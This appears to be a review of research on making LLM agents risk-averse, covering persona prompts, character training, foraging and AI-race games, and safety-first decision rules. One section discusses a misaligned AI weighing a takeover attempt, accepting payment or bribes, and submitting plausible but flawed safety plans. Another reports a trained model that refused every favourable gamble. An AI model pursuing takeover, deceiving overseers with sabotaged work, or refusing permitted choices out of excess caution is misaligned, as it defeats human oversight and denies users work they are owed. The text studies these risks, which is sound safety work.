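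Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, gave four small open-weight models various system prompts and compared how far each prompt shifted the models' choices in two risk games and their questionnaire answers. The choices accounted for about half of the combined shift when the prompt gave instructions about the game itself, such as to flip as many cards as possible, but only 15 per cent when it described thrill-seekers or Big Five profiles. An experimenter who checks a persona by asking the model how cautious it is may therefore get the expected answer even though the model's play has hardly changed.

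Okada and colleagues also ran 100 agents with no persona text and compared them with 764 people who had done the same task. The average curvature was 0.65 for the model and 0.74 for people. The model stopped slightly earlier on the line (at step 4.3 on average, against 4.9) and was attacked in fewer rounds (24 per cent against 33), but it earned about the same, 11.6 points per round against 11.4. The larger difference was in variety. The standard deviation of curvature was 0.19 among the agents and 0.33 among the people, so a group of identical models lacks the mix of bold and timid players that a human group would have. The "neutral" text barely changed the model's behaviour, which suggests that Llama-3.3-70B was already fairly cautious and that the cautious texts pushed it much further than it needed to go.

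### Biographies and economic risk personas

Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested whether a model can infer a person's attitude to risk from a biography. They had a large model write 400 biographies, half about men and half about women, and gave them to two small models, Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. The effect shrank as the task moved from describing a person to making that person's choices.

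When Liu and colleagues asked the Llama model for a description, it classified 94.5 per cent of the women as risk-averse, but only 24.5 per cent of the men. When it had to divide 10 dollars between a stock fund and government bonds, it put 5.11 dollars into stocks for the women and 6.33 for the men. Liu and colleagues also had the models choose between gambles and lists of sure amounts, then used the choices to estimate certainty equivalents and fit a curvature for gains. The curvature was 1.22 for both sexes with the Llama model and 1.01 for both with the OLMo model. Age made no significant difference either.

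The last test may understate the effect of biographies. The example prompt that Liu and colleagues print gives the gamble's average payoff, 130 dollars. A model could accept every sure amount above that figure and reject the rest, whatever biography it was given, and OLMo's near-neutral curvature would be consistent with that. Still, the first two tests are reason enough to avoid using biographies to set caution, since they also bring in the model's assumptions about men and women.

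Biographies that also include a goal have larger effects. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT-4.1 gamble as people of different means. The rich persona had 10,000 dollars and instructions to "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk", while the poor persona had instructions to take calculated risks. Sessions with the poor persona lasted 34 times as long. But the prompts changed both the bank balance and the goal, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

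### The same words in other models

Okada and colleagues tested only one model, and the effect of similar wording varies widely between models. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) scored six small models on a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, averaging over five phrasings of a cautious prompt. The prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 25.6 to 14.7, close to the minimum of 13, but lowered the score of a Qwen model specialised in mathematics only from 27.8 to 25.0. Adding up to 40 sample choices from a chosen utility function to the prompt did not make the models match that function more closely.

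*Humans Are More Diverse* reports newer evidence from a repeated game in which players race to develop a technology. In each round, they choose between slow, safe work and fast, unsafe work. Unsafe rounds raise the chance that the winner loses everything. The experimenters gave the models personas at six levels of risk tolerance. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50.5 percentage points in GPT-5-nano and by 98.3 in GPT-5.6 Terra, with five other models in between.

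Models also differ in how they respond to the levels between the extremes. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices about 7 per cent of the time with the two lowest levels, 38 per cent with the middle two and 58 per cent with the top two. For GPT-5.4-nano the figures were about 3, 95 and 99 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano's behaviour changes abruptly, much like the change in the foraging task, while GPT-5-nano responds more gradually, so a text that produces mild caution in one model could produce an extreme in another.

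Before people played the two-player version, they took a test of their attitude to risk in which they chose among real gambles. Their results had almost no relation to how often they played unsafe (a correlation of −0.015 among 341 people). A persona that moves a model by 50 points or more therefore acts as an instruction about how to play and doesn't reproduce what a cautious person would do in the same game.

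Models' risk attitudes may be steadier without a persona. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested kept their relative position across three very different tasks, including flying a drone and allocating clinical care. The language of the prompt can still affect them. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini simulated people choosing between lotteries. Switching from English to Chinese moved the estimated attitudes further from those of the real respondents.

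### Side effects of a cautious persona

A prompt can specify how risk-averse an agent should be, but doing so may cause errors even where risk aversion shouldn't affect the agent's choices. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested a text saying that the agent would pay at most 4 dollars for a coin toss worth 0 or 10, which corresponds to *a* of about 0.08 per dollar under constant absolute risk aversion. The agents then bid in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy in such an auction is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, whatever the others do, so a risk-averse bidder has no reason to bid less. Yet average underbidding grew from 2.67 to 4.71. In a matching procedure where honesty is also the best strategy, the error rate rose from 4.2 to about 18.8 per cent. Risk-neutral and risk-seeking texts also increased errors in the matching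 task, but by less, so part of the increase may come from mentioning risk at all.

A risk persona can change choices that have nothing to do with risk. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, found that changing a simulated user's attitude to risk also changed the colour of phone case that the model picked for that user. Adding that the user had no colour preference did not fix this. Between 38 and 76 per cent of cases still shifted, depending on the model, in tests that paired risk with colour and patience with sound. When the researchers attached colours to two investment funds, the estimated effect of the risk persona on the choice of fund changed by 25.5 percentage points.

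Some game experiments use colours as neutral names for actions, as *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* did. If hunting hare has the more muted colour, a cautious persona could make an agent choose it for the colour alone. Swapping the colours halfway through the runs would expose this, because an agent that is avoiding risk will keep hunting hare.

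## Training a model to be risk-averse

A cautious prompt stops working as soon as someone removes it, and the simplest ones made agents stop at the first step of the foraging task. Training changes the model's weights, so the caution should remain when the prompt changes. Most researchers who have tried this were concerned with AI safety rather than games. They want an AI with bad goals to accept a modest payment for behaving well instead of gambling on seizing power.

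### The case for paying cautious AIs

Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill make this argument in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought. A future AI might be misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developers did not intend. If it pursued those goals openly, the developers would modify it or shut it down, so it would have little to lose by trying to take control. Paying it for good behaviour would give it something to lose. The developers needn't know its goals, because money and computing power help with almost any goal.

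The size of the payment depends on the AI's attitude to risk. Suppose the AI believes that a takeover attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success, that failure would leave it with nothing, and that there is a 51 per cent chance people will pay what they promise. A risk-neutral AI would then demand 98 per cent of what it could gain by taking over (0.50 ÷ 0.51). Nobody would want to pay that much, and the AI would have little reason to believe anyone who offered it.

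An AI with constant absolute risk aversion asks for far less. Thornley and MacAskill write its utility as 1 − exp(−*ax*), which leads to the same choices as the version without the 1 and runs from 0 for no money towards 1 for unlimited wealth. If takeover succeeds with probability *p*, attempting it has an expected utility of practically *p*. A promise of *x* dollars that people keep with probability *q* has an expected utility of *q*(1 − exp(−*ax*)). The AI prefers the promise when

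*x* > (1/*a*) ln[*q*/(*q* − *p*)].

With *a* = 0.01 per dollar, the threshold is 100 × ln 51, or about 393 dollars. If the AI discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, that is equivalent to about 10 cents a day. An AI that was 90 per cent sure of being paid would settle for 81 dollars. But no promise is large enough unless the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful takeover. The argument also requires caution learned on small gambles to carry over to this enormous one, which developers can't safely offer in training.

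More risk aversion can make an AI less safe. With *a* = 0.1, the AI would rather steal 10 dollars with a 99 per cent chance of success than cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of 394 dollars. With *a* = 0.01, it would cooperate. Much weaker risk aversion could also be enough to prevent a takeover attempt. An AI with *a* of one-millionth per dollar is almost neutral about gambles of a thousand dollars, but a promise of about 4 million dollars would still deter it.

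The most obvious gap in this approach is that payment would not stop an AI that is nearly certain it would win, as Thornley and MacAskill accept. They hope to make deals with weaker AIs first, paying them to reveal bad goals or to help make later systems safe.

Outsiders could also offer to pay the AI. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the AI will probably trust its developers more, and that it would prefer a 51 per cent chance of 394 dollars to a 50 per cent chance of the whole universe. But the same reasoning applies to any outsider the AI trusts more than its developers. If the AI thought a criminal was 52 per cent likely to pay and its developers 51 per cent likely, the criminal could hire it for about 395 dollars, however much the developers offered.

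Payment also works poorly when people can't judge the work. A misaligned AI could submit a safety plan that looks sound but isn't, and still collect its wage. Thornley and MacAskill suggest audits, or delaying payment until people can evaluate the plan. A five-year delay would raise the 393 dollars to 633. Both help only if someone can eventually tell good work from bad.

Thornley and MacAskill concede that a very risk-averse AI that cares about human welfare might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly help people, because it slightly raises the chance of disaster. Paying the AI offsets this if it expects to be able to use the money to soften the disaster. An AI that is 90 per cent sure it could do so would tolerate roughly a tenfold increase in the risk, but it would need to be 99.9 per cent sure to tolerate a thousandfold increase. They therefore advise against combining this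 kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

Another worry is that cautious AIs would never make the failed takeover attempts that might warn people of the danger. In a forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one participant replied that waiting for such a warning means accepting attempts with a better than 1 per cent chance of success. The participant added that only an attempt that got quite far would be convincing enough to prompt international coordination.

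### Training on gambles

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tests whether caution learned on small gambles carries over to enormous ones. Its benchmark labels the answers "cooperate", "rebel" and "steal", but the model isn't playing a game with a partner. "Cooperate" is the option that an agent with *a* = 0.01 per dollar would choose, usually a likely, moderate payoff, and it represents accepting a wage from humans. "Moderate option" is a less confusing name, because in the stag hunt the likely, moderate payoff comes from hunting hare, which is the uncooperative action. A high "cooperate" score therefore doesn't mean that a model will cooperate with a partner.

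In one question, the model has 70,000 dollars in the bank and can take either of two gambles, losing all 70,000 if the gamble fails. The moderate option has an 86 per cent chance of gaining 28,000 dollars, and the other has a 78 per cent chance of gaining 890,000. An agent that chooses the moderate option gives up about 665,000 dollars on average to reduce the chance of ruin from 22 to 14 per cent, which shows how extreme *a* = 0.01 becomes when the stakes are high.

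The researchers used several methods and trained only on prizes of up to 100 dollars. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked answers, which here calculate expected utility and end in the correct choice. Tie training is the same, except that some questions have two or three equally good options. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one risk-averse and one risk-neutral, and makes the first more likely relative to the second. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it runs, without changing the weights.

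Before training, the small model Qwen3-8B chose the moderate option in 2 per cent of questions with astronomical stakes. This rose to about 70 per cent with fine-tuning or tie training, 52 per cent with preference training and 39 per cent with steering. The learned caution generalised surprisingly far, since the prizes in these questions were up to 98 orders of magnitude larger than in training. But the best versions still chose wrongly about three times in ten, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method is not yet a reliable failsafe. Recognising good answers was easier than producing them, and a model trained to score answers ranked risk-averse reasoning above reckless or overcautious reasoning in 99.6 per cent of pairs.

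Steering may depend heavily on the model. An earlier abstract of the paper reports poor results on Qwen and Gemma models and better ones on Llama. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) finds its steering pattern by matching a model's choices to its internal activity, and reports much greater control than two other methods over risky decisions, judgements of risk and written text.

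"Risk-averse" training can also mean reducing a model's rare but harmful outputs by concentrating on its worst-scoring answers. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews methods for doing this. A model trained this way might write fewer harmful replies and still prefer a long shot to a sure payment.

### Training from a description

Dhoot and colleagues wrote down what kind of agent they wanted and trained models to behave as though they had always read the description. This is character training, and it works in four steps:

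1. The researchers write a constitution, a list of 8 to 13 statements in the first person. One begins "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". Others give the utility formula and set *a* at 0.01 per dollar.
2. They put the constitution in a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any question. This version of the model is the teacher.
3. A second version, the student, answers open-ended questions without seeing the constitution. One question asks whether to leave a stable job for a less secure one that pays 20 per cent more.
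4. The program compares the probability that the student gave each token of its answer with the probability that the teacher would have given it, then adjusts the student to bring the two closer.

Distillation trains a student model to copy a teacher model's behaviour, without anyone marking answers right or wrong. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher would give it 0.3, the logarithm of the ratio is ln 2, or 0.69. Because this is positive, training makes the token less likely. If the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4, the logarithm is −0.69 and training makes the token more likely. Each student went through 500 rounds of distillation, with 128 answers per round. None of the questions was a menu of numbered gambles like those in the benchmark.

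The researchers trained two Qwen and two Gemma models on each of twelve constitutions. The constitutions had zero, two or four worked examples, used one of two styles of wording, and either included or omitted a list of sample utility values. For comparison, the researchers trained models on a risk-neutral constitution, a risk-seeking one and one about a person who looks after a small-town mineral collection.

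The table gives the percentage of moderate choices, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes. The last column is the best result from Dhoot and colleagues' own runs of Zhang's fine-tuning, tie training and preference training.

| Model | Before training | Best student | Its teacher | Best version trained on gambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3 | 53.7 | 84.6 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7 | 39.3 | 85.8 | 43.3 |
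| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7 | 85.6 | 87.3 | 65.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8 | 90.5 | 87.8 | 88.6 |

All four models followed the constitution when it was in the prompt, but only the Gemma students learned to follow it when it wasn't. Training on text about minerals raised Gemma-4-12B's score only to 22 per cent, so most of that model's improvement came from the content about risk. The comparison with Zhang's methods slightly favours the best student, because it was selected from twelve runs and each of the other methods had only one.

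The models chose the moderate option more often when their constitutions were worded declaratively rather than procedurally. Declarative statements describe the agent ("I am risk-averse"), while procedural ones specify what it should do when a situation arises ("Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control"). Gemma-4-31B chose the moderate option 80 per cent of the time with declarative wording and 57 per cent with procedural wording, averaged over six constitutions each. The advantage was only 4 to 6 percentage points in the other three models. Adding worked examples usually lowered the rate of moderate choices. Dhoot and colleagues suggest that a statement of identity describes the model's character in general, while a procedure applies only to the situation it names.

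### Altered formats and over-caution

A model trained on menus of gambles might learn to respond to the format instead of learning the preference, so Dhoot and colleagues tested other formats. They embedded the choice in a larger task, asked the model to act by calling a tool, replaced numbers with words such as "likely", or let the model divide a budget. For the two Qwen models, the best students averaged 0.90 and 0.95 across these four tests, while the versions trained on gambles averaged 0.46 to 0.57. In the budget test, for example, both fine-tuned Qwen models usually put the whole budget on the gamble. On the Gemma models, fine-tuning or tie training worked better than character training.

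The Qwen students did surprisingly well here, given how little they improved on the ordinary benchmark. The instructions may be part of the reason. The benchmark includes instructions to think briefly and return only a label, whereas the students got no system prompt in the altered tests. The constitution calls for a written calculation, and the two Qwen students typically used 2,500 to 3,900 tokens to divide a budget.

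A model could also score well by refusing every gamble. To prevent this, the constitution includes the clause "I am risk-averse, not timid" and says the agent should never give up a clearly good bet just to avoid a tiny chance of loss. Dhoot and colleagues also compared the students' choices with those of an overcautious agent with *a* = 0.1, ten times the target. In a fifth altered test with 64 questions, an agent with the target level of caution should always accept the gamble and the overcautious agent should always refuse.

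The Gemma-4-31B student refused all 64 gambles, while the Gemma-4-12B student accepted 59 per cent and the two Qwen students accepted 97 and 98 per cent. The 31B student also put nothing into the gamble in all 64 budget questions, usually in a two-token answer. It had the best score of the students on the ordinary benchmark, and its teacher had accepted every gamble in the fifth test. During training, the student had learned to refuse without doing the calculation, which would leave it as stuck in a repeated game as the foraging agents that never left step 1.

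The "steal" questions in the original benchmark are a less reliable test of over-caution. In one of them, the supposedly overcautious answer is worth $1,670 on average, while the correct answer is worth $614. A risk-neutral agent would also choose the overcautious answer, so a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model was too cautious or not cautious enough.

### A stronger preference for immediate reward

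Character training also made the models more likely to say they would take a smaller reward now over a larger one later. Averaged over the twelve constitutions, the rate rose from 55 to 68 per cent in Qwen3.5-9B, from 33 to 72 in Qwen3.8-27B, from 25 to 43 in Gemma-4-12B and from 7 to 26 in Gemma-4-31B. The text about minerals raised the rate in Qwen3.8-27B to 53 per cent, so the content about risk doesn't explain all of that model's increase. The same text didn't raise the rate in Gemma-4-31B.

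This side effect could matter in repeated games, where cooperation often depends on future rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with an unforgiving partner does at least as well as defecting if the chance of another round is at least one-half. Suppose the chance is 80 per cent, but the agent values each point in the next round at only 60 per cent of a point now. The agent then weights the next round at 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48, which is below one-half, so defecting becomes the better choice. Training meant to make an agent safer could therefore make it defect against its partner. So far the evidence comes only from multiple-choice questions, and models' stated preferences often predict their play poorly.

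### Steering a player's next move

In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, Chojnacki (2025) changed models' internal activity during a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The method used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond mainly to one idea. Chojnacki added or subtracted one feature at a time and measured the probability that the model would defect in round four after each of the 64 possible histories of the first three rounds.

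The small model Gemma-2B defected about 55 per cent of the time without steering, 22 per cent when Chojnacki added a feature linked to "sacrifice", and 69 per cent when he subtracted it. Llama-3-8B defected about 70 per cent of the time without steering, 47 per cent when he added a feature linked to good and bad faith, and 75 per cent when he subtracted it. The headline reduction of 28 percentage points compares adding the feature in Llama-3-8B with subtracting it. Compared with no steering, adding it lowered defection by only about 23 points.

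A feature's label is a poor guide to its effect. Gemma-2B defected 50 per cent of the time when a feature linked to "trust" was subtracted and 47 per cent when it was added, although trust seems central to the game. Features for the colour words that named the two actions had large effects, but this could mean only that steering made those words more likely. Chojnacki searched 2,339 features in Gemma-2B, so some of the largest effects may be partly due to chance. None of the features he discusses represents risk aversion. He also fixed the history and measured a single move, so no partner could respond to the steered model.

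Dhoot and colleagues did not test their students in a repeated game, and Zhang's benchmark consists of separate gambles, so neither study shows how a risk-trained model would treat a partner. To find out, an experimenter would have to tell the model how many dollars a point is worth, because that determines how much caution *a* = 0.01 produces. The model would also need to know who owns the points, because if they belonged to a user, under the constitution it should follow that user's attitude to risk instead of its own.

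## Avoiding risk while making steady progress

An agent told only to avoid risk can comply most easily by doing nothing. The agents that Okada and colleagues told to play safe never left the first step of the foraging task, and they did so without violating their prompt. When agents compete, holding back also leaves more for the others. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that bolder models took more opportunities and could gain when conservative models withdrew, while the conservative models could lose influence over the competition.

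A progress requirement requires the agent to gain at least a set amount per round, or to reach a target by the end. With the made-up odds used earlier for the foraging task, step 1 is the safest but earns less than 1 point per round on average, while step 3 earns about 7. An agent told only to avoid attacks stays at step 1, but one that must also earn at least 5 points per round goes to step 3. The requirement also gives an agent stuck at step 1 a reason to try the other steps, because it can see from its own record that step 1 never earns more than a point.

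### Three ways to combine caution and progress

Suppose an agent plays ten rounds, and in each round it chooses between a sure 40 dollars and a coin flip that pays 100 dollars or nothing. Taking the sure payment every time earns 400 dollars. Replacing a sure payment with a flip raises the average total by 10 dollars but also adds risk.

The designer can ask the agent to make as much progress as possible under a cap on risk. Suppose the agent may have at most a 5 per cent chance of finishing below 300 dollars. If it must fix the number of flips in advance, its best choice is five, which gives an average of 450 dollars. It then finishes below 300 only if it loses all five flips, which happens 3 per cent of the time. Ten flips would average 500 dollars but finish below 300 in 5.5 per cent of cases. This method applies the probability cap to the whole game, and it can still freeze an agent if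 only the safest action meets the cap. Designers who worry about the size of losses can instead cap the average loss across the worst outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk. *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria* (2021) describes control systems research that does this.

The designer can instead set a minimum rate of progress and minimize risk. Harry Markowitz's approach in finance does this by finding the lowest variance for a given average return. An agent that must average 42 dollars per round would flip twice and take eight sure payments, with a standard deviation of 71 dollars. Averaging 45 takes five flips and raises the standard deviation to 112. If the minimum is higher than what the safest action earns, the agent can't meet it by always taking that action. But this rule doesn't limit risk. An agent that must average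 50 has to flip every time, and no plan can average more than that.

The last option is to give the agent a target and a deadline, and have it maximize its chance of reaching the target in time. Missing the target is then the only bad outcome, so the designer doesn't need a separate measure of risk. But the agent has to reconsider its choice every round, because the right action depends on its total so far and the number of rounds left.

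### Bold when behind, safe when ahead

Taking the sure payment every round always reaches a target of 400 dollars but never reaches 450. Flipping every round reaches 450 if at least five flips win, which has a probability of 0.62. The agent can raise this probability to 0.82 by flipping only until sure payments in the remaining rounds are enough to reach the target.

Counting the 1,024 equally likely sequences of ten flips confirms the last figure. The first flip wins in 512 of them. The agent then has 100 dollars with nine rounds left, and nine sure payments bring it to 460. If the first flip loses, the agent keeps flipping. It secures the target on the third flip in 128 sequences, on the fifth in 64, on the sixth in 80, on the eighth in 36 and on the tenth in 23. That makes 843 successes, or 82 per cent.

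No other rule beats this one. A sure payment adds the same 40 dollars whenever the agent takes it, so an agent that is still short of its target loses nothing by flipping first and leaving the sure payments for later. In more complicated games a program can find the best action by working backwards from the deadline. If *f*(*s*, *n*) is the best chance of success with *s* dollars and *n* rounds left, then

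*f*(*s*, *n*) = the larger of *f*(*s* + 40, *n* − 1) and ½*f*(*s* + 100, *n* − 1) + ½*f*(*s*, *n* − 1),

where *f*(*s*, 0) is 1 if *s* has reached the target and 0 if it hasn't.

| Target | Always take the sure payment | Always flip | Flip until sure payments suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| $410 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| $450 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| $500 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

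The same rule therefore makes an agent cautious or bold depending on whether safe choices are enough to reach its target. An agent that never gambles with a target of 400 dollars will gamble in the first round if the target is raised to 410. Similarly, hunting hare in every round of a ten-round stag hunt guarantees 20 points, so an agent with a target of 20 never has to trust its partner. If the target is 21, the agent needs at least one successful stag hunt.

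The rule has drawbacks that the success rate doesn't reflect. With a target of 450 dollars, the agent ends up with 439 dollars on average, compared with 500 if it always flips, because it stops gambling once sure payments are enough to reach the target. When it misses the target, it averages only 306 dollars. After five losses in a row, it could still collect a sure 200 dollars, but it flips instead, because only five straight wins (a chance of 1 in 32) would reach the target. If the sixth flip also loses, the target is out of reach and the rule rates all actions equally. A designer should add a fallback for that case, such as taking the sure payment.

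### Investors, gamblers and hungry animals

Investors know this idea as safety first, which *Withdrawal Success Optimization* (2023) credits to the economist A. D. Roy. In 1952 Roy proposed choosing the portfolio least likely to fall below a disaster level. *Withdrawal Success Optimization* applies the rule to savers who plan a series of investments and withdrawals, and treats running out of money as the disaster.

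If returns follow a bell curve with average *m* and standard deviation σ, and the disaster level is *R*, Roy's rule picks the portfolio with the highest value of

(*m* − *R*)/σ.

This ratio explains why the agent changes its behaviour. When the average is above the threshold, a smaller σ increases the ratio, so the investor avoids variation. When the average is below the threshold, the ratio is negative and a larger σ brings it closer to zero, so the investor seeks variation. Roy's threshold was a disaster level, which usually lies below the average. With an ambitious target, the same rule leads the investor to gamble, and in models that allow borrowing, the investor may borrow heavily to reach the target.

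Shinji Kataoka suggested fixing the chance of success and maximizing the threshold. If the ten-round agent must succeed at least 80 per cent of the time, the highest target it can accept is 460 dollars. A blend of safety first and ordinary utility, which *Withdrawal Success Optimization* attributes to Levy and Levy, would also give the agent some reason to care how far it falls short of the target. Other rules rank survival above everything else, as *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2026) explains. Under such a rule, no gain makes up for even a slightly higher chance of ruin, so an agent that can always reduce that chance by standing still will do so.

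Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a gambler who wants to reach a fixed sum before going broke. If each bet is unfavourable, the best strategy is bold play, which means staking everything, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less. Suppose the gambler wins each bet 40 per cent of the time and wants to turn 10 dollars into 20. A single 10-dollar bet succeeds 40 per cent of the time, but betting a dollar at a time succeeds only 1.7 per cent of the time, because each extra bet gives the house another chance to profit. If the bets are favourable and there is no deadline, small stakes are best.

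A deadline changes this. *How to Gamble If You're in a Hurry* (Ekhad and Zeilberger, 2011) considers a gambler who wins 60 per cent of bets and wants to turn 100 dollars into 200. Staking a dollar at a time almost always succeeds but takes about 500 rounds. Staking everything takes one round and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Staking roughly a tenth of the current total succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time and takes about 45 rounds. For a fixed deadline, the paper computes the best stake with a recurrence like the one above. The ten-round agent also has favourable flips and needs to hurry only because of its deadline.

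Bold play isn't always right even when the odds are bad, because most games limit the stake. Schweinsberg (2018) explains why in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*. For example, suppose a gambler has $49, needs $100 and may stake at most $30. If they stake $30 and lose, three wins take them from $19 to $38, $68 and $98, which is $2 short. If they stake $29 and lose, three wins take them from $20 to $40, $70 and $100. When wins are rare enough, the smaller bet is better. An agent in a game with a fixed payoff table also faces a limited stake, so it should calculate its best move instead of taking the biggest gamble available.

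Biologists applied the same logic to foraging. A small bird that won't survive the night on its expected food has little to lose by trying a feeder that gives a lot of food or none. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes the experiment that began this research, in which Caraco and colleagues let yellow-eyed juncos choose between a steady and a variable feeder with the same average. Birds preferred the steady feeder when they had plenty of energy and the variable one when they were running short. David Stephens turned this into the energy budget rule. Lim and colleagues later revised the rule, arguing that animals should become indifferent to risk when their reserves are very low or very high. The coin-flip agent is similarly indifferent in the first round when its target is 10 dollars or 10,000, because its choice doesn't affect its chance of success.

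The rule has not described animal behaviour well. *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* notes that an extensive literature gives it only weak support. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, mice deprived of food or water became more averse to risk, the opposite of what the rule predicts. Rats in *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* avoided variable patches when travel between patches was short but showed no preference when it was long, so a poorer environment removed their caution without making them seek risk. The rule's arithmetic still holds, but these results suggest that agents won't necessarily follow it on their own. A designer who wants a language model to take more risk when it falls behind should tell it to do so and test whether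 it does.

### A race against a rival

In the coin-flip game the target stays still. In a race it moves, because the agent has to finish ahead of somebody else. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play two companies developing a technology. In each round both choose at the same time between Safe development, which moves a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moves it 1.5 steps. The round also pays points:

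| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays Safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **Agent plays Unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round, it has a 20 per cent chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end wins 100 points, or each gets 50 if they tie. The winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. A company that finishes behind keeps its round payoffs and faces no setback, however often it played Unsafe.

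These expected payoffs assume that neither player ever changes their action. Two Safe players tie, so each gets 50 + 9 × 1 = 59. A Safe player facing an Unsafe one loses the race and gets 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. If the maximum risk is *m*, the Unsafe player in that race gets (1 − *m*) × (100 + 9 × 2.4) = (1 − *m*) × 121.6. Two Unsafe players tie, and each gets (1 − *m*) × (50 + 9 × 2) = (1 − *m*) × 68.

| Agent's strategy | Against always Safe | Against always Unsafe |
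|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe, 10% maximum risk | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| Always Unsafe, 60% maximum risk | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| Always Unsafe, 90% maximum risk | 12.2 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, Unsafe is the better reply to either strategy, and two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. When it is between about 51.5 and 92.1 per cent, each pure strategy is the best reply to itself. At 60 per cent, for example, against a Safe rival Safe gets 59 and Unsafe gets 48.6, while against an Unsafe rival Unsafe gets 27.2 and Safe gets 5.4. At 90 per cent, the corresponding payoffs are 59 and 12.2 against a Safe rival, and 6.8 and 5.4 against an Unsafe one.

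An instruction to avoid risk is ambiguous here because both actions are risky. Unsafe can lead to a setback, while Safe can leave the agent with an average of only 5.4 points if its rival plays Unsafe. A maximin agent, which picks the option with the best worst case, would play Safe if it compared actual payoffs, because Safe guarantees at least 3 points over five rounds and Unsafe can end in nothing. If it compared average payoffs and considered only these two strategies, it would play Unsafe, which guarantees an average of 27.2 points at a maximum risk of 60 per cent and 6.8 at 90 per cent, compared with 5.4 for Safe. Which strategy has the higher average also depends on how likely the rival is to play Safe throughout. For Safe to come out ahead, that probability must be at least 68 per cent when the maximum risk is 60 per cent, which makes Unsafe risk-dominant, but only 3 per cent when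 the maximum risk is 90 per cent.

Players who can change their action have better options. Against a rival that always plays Unsafe, a player can choose Safe once and Unsafe from then on. It stays half a step behind, never faces a setback and earns 0.6 + 8 × 2 = 16.6 points on average, compared with 6.8 for always playing Unsafe at 90 per cent risk. Always playing Safe is also vulnerable, because a rival that plays Unsafe once and Safe afterwards wins by half a step. In a nine-round race at 90 per cent risk, that rival has only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. When Fernández Domingos and Han added players who copy their rival's last move, always playing Safe was no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium was to start Safe and then copy.

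The rules also reward players for taking risks when they are behind. A player who expects to lose the race can play Unsafe, which earns more per round, without fearing a setback. A leader could lose the prize, and in a nine-round race at 90 per cent, each Unsafe round adds 10 percentage points to its chance of losing everything.

### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han published their results in July 2026. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished the experiment, and the prize was worth 2 pounds. To measure attitudes to risk, they asked participants to choose among six gambles, ranging from a sure 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. This choice did not predict how often participants played Unsafe. The estimated effect was small and in the unexpected direction, with people who chose riskier gambles playing Unsafe slightly less.

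That result is less surprising given that both choices carry risk. A cautious person might play Safe to avoid the setback or Unsafe to avoid losing the race, and the two tendencies could cancel out. A single choice among six gambles is also a rough measure of a person's attitude to risk.

The size of the setback risk also mattered less than expected. From the second round on, people played Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 per cent. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted a difference between the two higher levels, but they found none. They added the 10 per cent condition afterwards.

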